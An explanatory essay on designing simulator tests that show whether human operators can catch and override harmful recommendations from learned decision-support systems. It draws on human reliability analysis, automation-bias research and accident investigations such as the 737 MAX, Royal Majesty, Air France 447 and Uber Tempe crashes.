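# Testing whether human operators can intervene when learned decision-support systems fail

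## What the test must show, and why past records cannot show it

A learned decision-support system is software, trained on data, that recommends or ranks decisions for a person who can accept or reject them. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspect regions on brain scans, and employers use them to rank applicants. The operator works with the system and has the authority to overrule or stop it. Organisations commonly rely on operators to notice and correct the software's serious errors. Legislators do too, most prominently in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates only an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. When a system has run for years with no recorded failure,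 it is hard to tell whether its operators have real control, because nobody has seen them deal with a failure. Testers therefore have to produce a failure deliberately, usually in a simulator, and observe what operators do.

Suppose a power company installs a learned tool that recommends which lines to open or close so that the flow on each stays within its limit. An operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. Opening the wrong line pushes its flow onto neighbouring lines, and if one of those overloads and disconnects, the failure can spread. The operator has 10 minutes after a harmful recommendation appears to reject it, or to reverse the action if it has already taken effect. The company relies on the single claim that if the tool recommends a harmful action, the operator will stop it in time. The tool has caused no trouble so far. When the company stages a harmful recommendation in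 a simulator, 24 of 30 operators stop it.

### The four stages of an intervention

"Stopping it" requires people to do several different things. Human reliability analysis, a family of methods that estimate the probability of human error from the features of a task, treats these separately. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2022, models a human action as detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, with coordination between teams as a fifth function when several teams take part. If any of these fails, the whole action generally fails. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence for people who oversee AI systems: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

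The grid operator has to notice, diagnose, decide and act. Noticing fails when the operator never looks at the display that shows the neighbouring line's flow climbing, though the same person might fix the problem in a minute if a colleague pointed it out. Diagnosis fails when the operator sees the flow climb, attributes it to the evening peak, and asks a power station to change its output while the wrong line stays open. Deciding fails when the operator knows exactly what is wrong but waits for one more reading, or reasons that the tool has been right for months and is probably right now. Acting fails when the operator makes the correct decision but the command goes to the wrong breaker, or the operator's account lacks permission to override.

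Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive a similar breakdown from moral responsibility. Their effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. An overseer who meets the other conditions can still fail because the stop button does not work, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind drifts. Fitting intentions have no direct counterpart in the nuclear method's four functions, but they affect deciding, because an operator who suspects harm may still accept the tool's output when productivity targets reward quick acceptance.

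A single pass rate doesn't show which of the four stages failed. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all four succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), which is close to 24 operators in 30. The pass rate is nearly the same if three stages always succeed and the other succeeds 80% of the time. But the remedy depends on which stage failed. A better alarm helps if the six operators who failed never noticed the problem, but not if they noticed it and had no permission to act. So the company needs to know at which stage each failed attempt went wrong.

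Analysts separate the stages for convenience, but real operators skip some and return to others. An operator who distrusts a recommendation may reject it first and diagnose the problem afterwards. To stop a harmful action, the operator only needs to see the harm coming, and can find out later why the tool recommended it.

### What a clean record leaves out

Suppose the tool can fail in several distinct ways. For each, write f for the number of times a year it happens and p for the probability that an operator stops it in time. The expected number of failures a year that get past the operator is then

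f₁(1 − p₁) + f₂(1 − p₂) + f₃(1 − p₃) + …

with one term for each kind of failure. An organisation whose system has never failed lacks all the ingredients: how often failures happen (the values of f), in what ways they happen (the list of terms), and how people respond (the values of p).

Operator tests measure p, the probability that the operator stops a harmful recommendation, and only for failures that someone thought to put in the simulator. Engineers can identify candidates by analysis, for example by looking for grid conditions that the training data barely cover or sensors whose faults would mislead the tool. But the company may have no way to find out how often each failure occurs. With the same simulator result of p = 0.8, a tool that makes one harmful recommendation a year gets one past the operator every five years on average, and a tool that makes one a century does so every 500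 years.

The service record gives some evidence about f, but less than people tend to assume. If future use resembles past use, the expected failure rate after N recommendations without a failure is on the order of 1 in N. At 20 recommendations a day, 100 days without a failure give an N of 2,000, which is compatible with a harmful recommendation about every 100 days. Evidence for a rate of one a century would take roughly a century of use without a failure. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that classical statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing, and that models which extrapolate from a program's improving reliability do not avoid the problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* likewise places many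 requirements for critical software near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Both works concern very demanding targets. A company that could tolerate a harmful recommendation every month would learn a good deal from 100 days without one, because a tool with that failure rate would have less than a 4% chance of going that long without a failure.

The record is much less useful for estimating p. As long as the tool is right, an operator who checks every recommendation against the line flows leaves the same log as one who clicks "accept" without looking. The record may also contain failures that nobody recognised, because the company could carry out a bad switching action on a mild day with plenty of spare capacity and never find out.

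### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

A hand-written program with a clean record raises the same difficulty, but learning adds to it. In older software, engineers wrote the rules, so someone who doubted an output could, with effort, find the rule behind it, whereas a trained model has no written rule to consult. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that users therefore have to work out from experience how the system behaves, and that they often get it wrong. A clean record makes this worse, because an operator who has seen only correct recommendations has had no chance to learn when to expect incorrect ones.

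A wrong output also doesn't have to look wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable diagnostic model that is given an input unlike its training data. The model may confidently predict a low risk of malignancy instead of failing safely, and a busy clinician then stops considering alternatives. On the grid, a harmful recommendation would arrive in the same format as the good ones, perhaps with the same confidence score. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning one with no alarm or message.

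The model's behaviour can also change. A new solar farm alters the pattern of power flows, so an unchanged model receives data it was not built for. Or the supplier retrains the model, and it starts to favour different lines. Endsley points out that users may not know that anything has changed. Last year's clean record therefore applies only to the model and grid as they were then, and a pass in the simulator goes out of date in the same way.

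### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) drew on process plants and flight decks to explain why operators may struggle to take over from automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when conditions are abnormal. But operators used to get practice from the routine work that the machine now does. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People learn how a plant behaves by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall that knowledge quickly only if they use it often. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average but has less because of the lost practice.

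The shortage of time makes intervening harder. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The grid operator has only 10 minutes for everything. An operator who has not been following the network closely must use some of that time to work out what it is doing, while the neighbouring line heats up.

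Asking the operator to watch more carefully does not help much either. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if the company installed the computer because it decides better than a person can, it is unclear on what basis the person should judge its decisions. Conventional automation can hide its own failures too, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault holds the readings steady until the fault is beyond control.

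How much of this applies to decision support is debatable. The operators in the 1983 paper mostly watched automatic controllers, whereas the grid operator approves each action. Bainbridge thought that approving actions would not keep a person in practice. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". That seems right for an operator who only approves, but less so for one who works out an answer before looking at the tool's. The vigilance finding applies less well because it concerns settings where very little happens, and a control room has phones, alarms and a steady flow of recommendations.

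Endsley later stated the general worry as the automation conundrum, which holds that the more reliable and robust the automation, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Her 2023 doubts about the capabilities of AI systems are now dated, but the conundrum becomes more serious as the systems improve. For the power company, a long clean record is therefore reason to expect a lower f but also to fear a lower p.

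### Automation bias and being out of the loop

Researchers have named two conditions that lower p, and they are easy to confuse. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough against other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a line overloads, the tool recommends nothing, and the operator does nothing. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as opening a line although the displays show its neighbour close to the limit. The company's claim concerns only commission errors. If every trial contains a harmful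 recommendation, the company learns nothing about omission errors.

Because of this bias, multiplying the tool's error rate by the operator's does not give their joint error rate. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases and an unaided operator in 5%, multiplying gives 0.05%, which would be correct if they erred independently. Endsley argues that people tend to anchor on the recommendation and then gather evidence for or against it, so the tool's mistake enters the operator's reasoning at the start. The relevant p is the probability that the operator catches the error with the tool's wrong answer on the screen, and neither the software's test results nor the operator's exam results contain it. This is why Endsley insists, in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, that testing establish how the technology interacts with people as well as expose software errors.

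An operator is out of the loop when they have been monitoring rather than acting and have lost track of the situation or lost the skill to take over. This has contributed to major accidents, including in power grids. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe how such an operator may be slow or unable to detect the failure, decide whether to step in, or find the right course of action.

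An operator can have either condition without the other. One operator may know the state of every line and still defer to the tool, while another may thoroughly distrust the tool but, after a quiet night, have no idea what state the network is in. More grid data will probably not help the first operator, and a warning about over-trust will not help the second.

### Which goal of oversight the test addresses

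Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires people to correct wrong outputs and accept right ones well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

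The power company's test addresses error detection. In a pure handover, the tool would shut down or display a warning that it could not cope, so the operator would at least know they had to act. In this test, the operator gets no such warning. The test still includes part of a handover, because an operator who rejects the recommendation must keep running an overloaded grid and find another way to relieve it.

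If a trial measures only error detection, an operator who rejects every recommendation will score perfectly, while making the tool useless and perhaps the grid less safe. Including sound recommendations in the trial exposes that strategy. Testing for synergy, the more demanding goal, would also expose it, but the company would have to run the same situations with the operator alone, with the tool alone, and with both together, and compare the results.

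## What accidents reveal about operators surprised by automation

Accidents give outsiders a rare chance to see how operators dealt with an unstaged failure. Investigators use recovered recordings to establish what the automation did and when, then compare that with what the people did. Five well-documented accidents between 1995 and 2019 each involved an automation surprise, meaning that an automated system did something its operator did not expect, or failed to do something the operator did expect. None of the systems was quite like the power company's tool, since most of them acted first and left a person to stop them. But in every case an organisation had relied on that person to step in, and the official findings are detailed enough to show what a test would have needed to include to cast doubt on that reliance.

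### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. In the original design, MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

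Boeing did test pilots' responses to this in a simulator before the aircraft entered service. After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed that work in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drawing on the preliminary accident reports. Boeing had assumed that:

- pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure;
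- countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions;
- pilots follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. That procedure includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor and then trimming by hand. On this basis, Boeing rated an uncommanded MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how demanding the requirements for equipment, procedures and training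 would be.

In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the control column grow heavier and see the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying the response to unwanted movement regardless of the cause. This approach lets one trial stand in for every possible cause, but only if the cause has no other effects that pilots would notice. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. Boeing's trials included none of these warnings.

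Three crews faced the failure in service. On the first flight, a Lion Air aircraft took off with its left sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted and ran until landing. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds and the crew trimmed it back. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned almost immediately. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, and landed safely.

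On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off in the same aircraft, as Lion Air flight 610, with the same false reading. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, which suggests the disagreeing instruments took up much of the crew's attention. The crew countered MCAS with the trim switches, lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, and raised them again. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, which they countered only in part. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

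The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, came closer to responding as Boeing had assumed. After two MCAS inputs they discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, probably used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and the electric trim motor that could have relieved the load was off. About half a minute before impact the data show two brief electric trim inputs, so the motor had probably been reconnected. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Four months earlier the FAA had ordered an emergency change to the flight manual, which described the effects of a false reading and included an instruction to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight.

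The NTSB pointed out that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the crew who landed safely. All three countered the stabiliser's movement with the ordinary controls, but none immediately treated it as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had expected the movement to be continuous. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about 10 seconds, stopped, and started again five seconds after the pilots' own correction, so a crew might well have thought that each correction had worked. The crew of flight 610 noticed the movement and kept countering it, but apparently never diagnosed the problem. The Ethiopian crew lost the aircraft even though they seem to have diagnosed it.

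A more revealing trial would have fed the simulator a false reading from one sensor at take-off, so that the crew faced all the alarms this fault sets off. It would also have continued for several minutes after the crew raised the flaps. MCAS could then have activated again after each correction, and crews who used the cutout switches late would have had to fly the aircraft in the state they had left it in. The same applies to the power company's tool. A faulty flow meter that misleads it may also set off alarms elsewhere in the control room, and a trial that shows operators only the bad recommendation would then be easier than the real event.

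In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. One asked the FAA to require that, wherever Boeing assumes pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, it consider every alert that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training if pilots might respond differently. Another asked for the same requirement for other US-certified transport aircraft, and a third asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators. Two more asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and then to write those methods into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design. The last two recommendations called for standards for systems that show pilots which of several alerts to deal with first, and for a requirement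 to install such systems.

Fuller trials in December 2019 did find problems. Crews from four airlines flew several emergencies, including failures like those in the crashes, in a simulator running Boeing's corrected software. Claims Journal reported that no crew lost the aircraft, but that crews failed to finish checklists related to MCAS and had difficulty with sensor failures and false airspeed and altitude readings. These crews had already received extra training. Because of the results, Boeing dropped its long-held position that pilots of earlier 737s needed no simulator training for the MAX. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), whose task included checking that ordinary airline pilots could manage the new design's failures, found the redesign safe for return to service. It left one alarm issue open, asking Boeing for a longer-term way to give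 the airspeed alert its proper priority.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Unlike the 737 crews, who had too many warnings at once, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had hardly any. On 10 June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the NTSB traced the error to the cable of the satellite-positioning antenna, which had come loose within about an hour of departure. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by that estimate while the wind and sea pushed the ship steadily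 west, and the crew did not notice for more than 34 hours.

The satellite receiver had given a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The map on the console looked just as it did when the satellite signal was good.

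The officers were relying on another alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot also worked by dead reckoning, from the same heading and speed data, so once the receiver switched modes, the two positions agreed almost perfectly and both were wrong. The officers also marked the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. The ship carried a working Loran-C radio-navigation set that would have exposed the error. The power company's operators could make the same mistake if they check the tool's recommendations against a display that uses the same faulty meter.

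Other clues appeared in the last few hours. The chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. His relief, the second officer, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did not act on them. The depth alarm could have given as much as 40 minutes' warning, but it was set to zero, the setting the crew normally used in port.

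All the watch officers testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, so asking them about the symbols would not have exposed the weakness. Experience had taught them to expect a more obvious sign of failure. When the signal had dropped out before, the map had jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded, but this time neither happened. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not realise that the alarm could miss such a failure. They had trained on the job for a few weeks, mostly in routine conditions. The autopilot's manual warned of the possibility that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

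To reproduce this accident in a simulator, testers would disconnect the antenna early in an uneventful watch and otherwise leave the officers alone. Because the ship would drift slowly, the test would have to run for hours, or start with the ship already off course and a plausible chart handed over by the previous watch. The simulator would also need to show buoys and lights that fitted the ship's true position. A half-hour exercise with a clear alarm would not test whether the officers could notice the slow drift themselves.

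### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents

Patriot batteries are ground units that fire missiles at incoming threats. During the 2003 war in Iraq, they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. They also fired on two friendly aircraft, a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado according to the U.S. Army, and three crew members died. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Department of Defense, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-attacking missile.

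Operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so an aircraft misclassified as a missile would presumably have looked the same as a real one. Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by exchanging coded signals, but that system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars, and some had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters. The task force's public summary, an extract from a classified report, gives no figure for how long the crews had to decide.

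The batteries operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that such a design would be necessary under a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were only nine ballistic missile engagements, alongside 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The batteries wrongly engaged two of those flights, or about one in 20,000. Yet two of the eleven engagements were therefore friendly fire, or 18%, the same proportion the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives. When real threats are rare, even a very low error rate can make a substantial share of the alarms false.

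Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills for keeping track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Bainbridge had described this kind of skill loss twenty years earlier.

A trial that included only missile attacks would have rewarded crews for trusting the software. A better trial would have added hours of friendly traffic, an aircraft wrongly labelled as a missile, a failed identification signal and a poor link to headquarters. It would still have needed some real missiles, because otherwise a crew that never fired would have passed. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but that would probably help only if they had evidence about the target besides the computer's label.

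### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, found that the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds later. All 228 people on board died.

The crew could see and hear signs of this failure. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, a stall warning sounded briefly twice, and a series of messages appeared on a monitoring screen. The captain had just left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots in the seats. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other quickly recognised that they had lost the speed readings, asked his colleague several times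 to descend, and called the captain. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up. The pilots never referred to the warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that he had made things worse.

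The BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and never diagnosed the stall. It attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection" (quoted in FlightGlobal). The co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude (Occupational Health & Safety, *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training*, 2012).

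This failure could have been tested before the crash, because Airbus and Air France already knew about deficiencies in the probes and had begun replacing them two days earlier. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but he was not in the cockpit when the airspeed readings became unreliable. A useful test would have put two co-pilots alone in a simulated cruise, without telling them what was coming, and reproduced both the delicate handling at that altitude and the stall warning's stopping and starting. The power company's trial should likewise use the people who might be on duty when the tool fails, including on a night shift with the supervisor out of the room.

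### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's software had to recognise what was in front of it, and developers usually use models trained on examples for that task, so this case is the closest of the five to the power company's learned tool.

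In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB established that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive reports that it kept switching between labels such as "vehicle" and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, each switch reset the tracking, so the system did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in such a situation and relied on the operator instead. The system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

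A car at 45 mph covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. This car covered less than 4 metres in the last 0.2 seconds. An operator watching the road would have had time to intervene, but the alarm came too late to act on. The operator was looking down, watching a video on her phone (Fortune, 2019). She looked up about one second before the car struck and killed the pedestrian, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

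The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that seems to work. It faulted Uber for not guarding against this. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The operator's decision to watch a video and Uber's decision to rely on one unsupported person both help explain the crash, but a test could have informed only Uber's decision.

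Uber needed to know whether operators would still be looking at the road on a familiar route where nothing usually happened. Asking them to watch for a pedestrian and brake would not have shown this, because most would presumably have done so. The operator in Tempe was 19 minutes into the drive and on her second lap of the route when the crash happened. A simulator trial would therefore need a long, dull drive with the operator's own phone within reach, followed by one pedestrian and no useful alarm. Without staging a failure, Uber could also have used recordings from the car's inward-facing camera to see how often operators looked away on ordinary drives.

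### How often surprises end without harm

Operators failed in these accidents, but a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots suggests that they usually cope when automation surprises them. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) describes the survey, which asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The original analysis, in *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts), estimated about three such surprises per pilot per year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. At these rates, an airline with 1,000 such pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, some 300 of them reportable because the aircraft entered an undesired state, and probably no accident.

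Of the pilots who said how they discovered the surprise, 89% noticed it themselves, 7% learned of it from an alerting system, and 5% learned of it from the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker treat this as evidence for the theory that people fit what they see to what they expect until the mismatch becomes too large, and against the theory that surprises come from excessive trust. They also point out that 59% of pilots trusted the automation no less afterwards, and that pilots blamed too much trust or complacency for only 38 of the 180 surprises they reported.

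The survey is weaker evidence on that question than on frequency, because pilots can report only surprises that somebody eventually noticed. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, could have truthfully reported no surprises for 34 hours. Pilots most often attributed their surprise to a system malfunction (63% of cases). De Boer and Dekker argue that aircraft systems rarely malfunction, and so reinterpret this answer as a lack of understanding. They may be right, but the pilots did not give that explanation themselves. The frequency estimate also depends on memory, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that most surprises end harmlessly.

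Accident reports cannot supply p, the probability that an operator stops a failure in time. Investigators choose cases because the intervention failed, so their reports would suggest that p is zero whether operators normally catch half of all failures or 99% of them. Estimating p also requires the successes, which organisations seldom record. The Lion Air crew who landed safely are an exception, largely because their aircraft crashed on its next flight and investigators studied the earlier one. The problems their captain reported to an engineer after landing, as listed by the NTSB, were the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the control column feels. The list does not include the repeated nose-down movement, which the crew had stopped.

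### Cues that look clear afterwards

Readers of the *Royal Majesty* case know from the start that the ship is off course, so every light and missing buoy looks like a warning. The officers had an innocent explanation for some of these signs. The chief officer saw a radar target at the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the buoy, and it matched the map on his screen.

Fishermen also radioed a cruise ship that evening and gave its position, more than an hour and a half before the grounding. They meant to say that large cruise ships did not normally sail there. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the call, and judged it reasonable that he did not respond, although in hindsight it looks like the clearest warning of all. The position given was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, the message conveyed no urgency, and the fishermen were mostly speaking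 Portuguese to each other. Even allowing for hindsight, the NTSB was much less forgiving about the lookouts' reports and the buoy he claimed to have seen.

Testers who turn an accident into a trial can easily make the trial too simple, because they know which cue matters and tend to make it stand out. If the power company stages a harmful recommendation on a quiet afternoon, the rising flow on the neighbouring line will be the only notable change on the screen. In real operation, that flow might rise during the evening peak, when flows are rising everywhere and the operator has good reason to consider it normal.

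## Stating what the operator must do, and by when

"A human can override it" is true of any system with a working stop button, even if nobody ever presses the button in time. One successful override seems to confirm it, and a missed one doesn't contradict it. For a trial to count against the power company's claim, the claim has to name the operator, the failure, the action, the time allowed, the workload and the success rate. For one kind of failure it might read:

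*When the tool recommends opening a line whose loss would overload its neighbour, and gives no warning, a qualified operator working alone through the evening peak will reject the recommendation, or close the line again, within 10 minutes of its appearance, at least nine times in ten.*

### What each part of the claim rules out

Specifying "working alone" stops the company from running the trial with a supervisor nearby to help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) to review plants that rely on a person to do something for safety. The guidance similarly requires the analysis to assume the smallest crew that the plant's operating rules allow. If the action needs more people, the applicant has to justify assuming that they would arrive in time.

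Omission errors give the operator no recommendation to reject, so they need a separate claim with a different action. Observers should be able to agree on whether the operator took that action. Phoning a colleague about rising flow on a line is sensible, but it shouldn't count as the required action because it doesn't relieve the line.

Both high and low workload can impair performance. The NRC warns that a crew under high workload may finish every task on time but have little or no margin for an added complication, and that too little work leads to inattention. An operator who copes with a failure during the evening peak might miss the same failure at four in the morning, so the company should write a second claim for the quiet shift.

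The company should base the required success rate, p, on how much harm it can tolerate. If the system makes f harmful recommendations a year, an average of f(1 − p) will get past the operator. If the company expects one a year and can accept one getting through every 10 years, p must be at least 0.9, so 24 successes in 30 (80%) falls short. With two a year, p must be at least 0.95. The company doesn't know f, so it has to pick a pessimistic value and write it down.

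"Nine times in ten" is still ambiguous. It could mean that every operator succeeds in 90% of attempts, or that nine operators in ten always succeed and the tenth never does. The expected harm is the same if all the operators work equal hours, but in the second case the grid has no protection whenever the tenth operator is on duty. A trial in which each person faces the failure only once cannot distinguish these cases.

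A company may need dozens of such claims. It can find them in its own safety documents, wherever the argument depends on a person doing something. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), better known as NUREG-0711, has applicants list "important human actions" in much the same way. They take some from the plant's risk analysis and add every action that the accident analyses depend on, even if the risk analysis does not rank it as important.

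### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the start of a failure and the last moment at which intervention prevents harm. Its length depends on how heavily loaded the neighbouring line is, how fast it heats up, and when its protection disconnects it. Here, engineers have calculated a budget of 10 minutes. The company then estimates how long the operator needs, counting the time to decide as part of diagnosis.

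| Stage | Planned (minutes) | Slow to notice (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 6 |
| Diagnose and decide | 4 | 4 |
| Act | 1 | 1 |
| Time needed | 8 | 11 |
| Left out of 10 | 2 in reserve | 1 too late |

An operator who takes 6 minutes to notice the problem exceeds the reserve by a minute. The remaining work takes five minutes and only four are left, so the line disconnects a minute before the correction takes effect, even though the operator diagnosed the problem and acted exactly as planned.

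Timing has to start when the harmful recommendation appears, whether or not anyone has seen it. If the company instead timed operators from when they first reacted to the rising flow, it would record the late attempt as a five-minute response, half the time allowed.

The 10-minute budget is itself an estimate. On a hot afternoon the neighbouring line might start closer to its limit and leave only 7 minutes, and the 8-minute plan would then fail even if everyone performed as expected. The NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires describes two ways to handle such uncertainty. Analysts can assume the worst, for example that the fire disables everything in a room at once, or make a realistic estimate and account for each uncertainty separately. The power company's simplest option is to base its claim on the shortest budget it considers credible.

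To estimate how long the operator needs, the NRC has applicants break the action into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm or selecting a procedure, and estimate a time for each. The times can come from interviews, operating records, mock-ups or panels of experts, though the NRC warns that expert judgement is open to bias. Applicants can count only the alarms and displays that would still work during the event. The power company could not include a warning light driven by the meter that misled the tool.

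Published response times may not transfer to new equipment either. The NRC cautioned that the time intervals in the 1994 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard on response times came from work with analogue controls and might be wrong for digital ones. The current edition is *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

### How large the reserve should be

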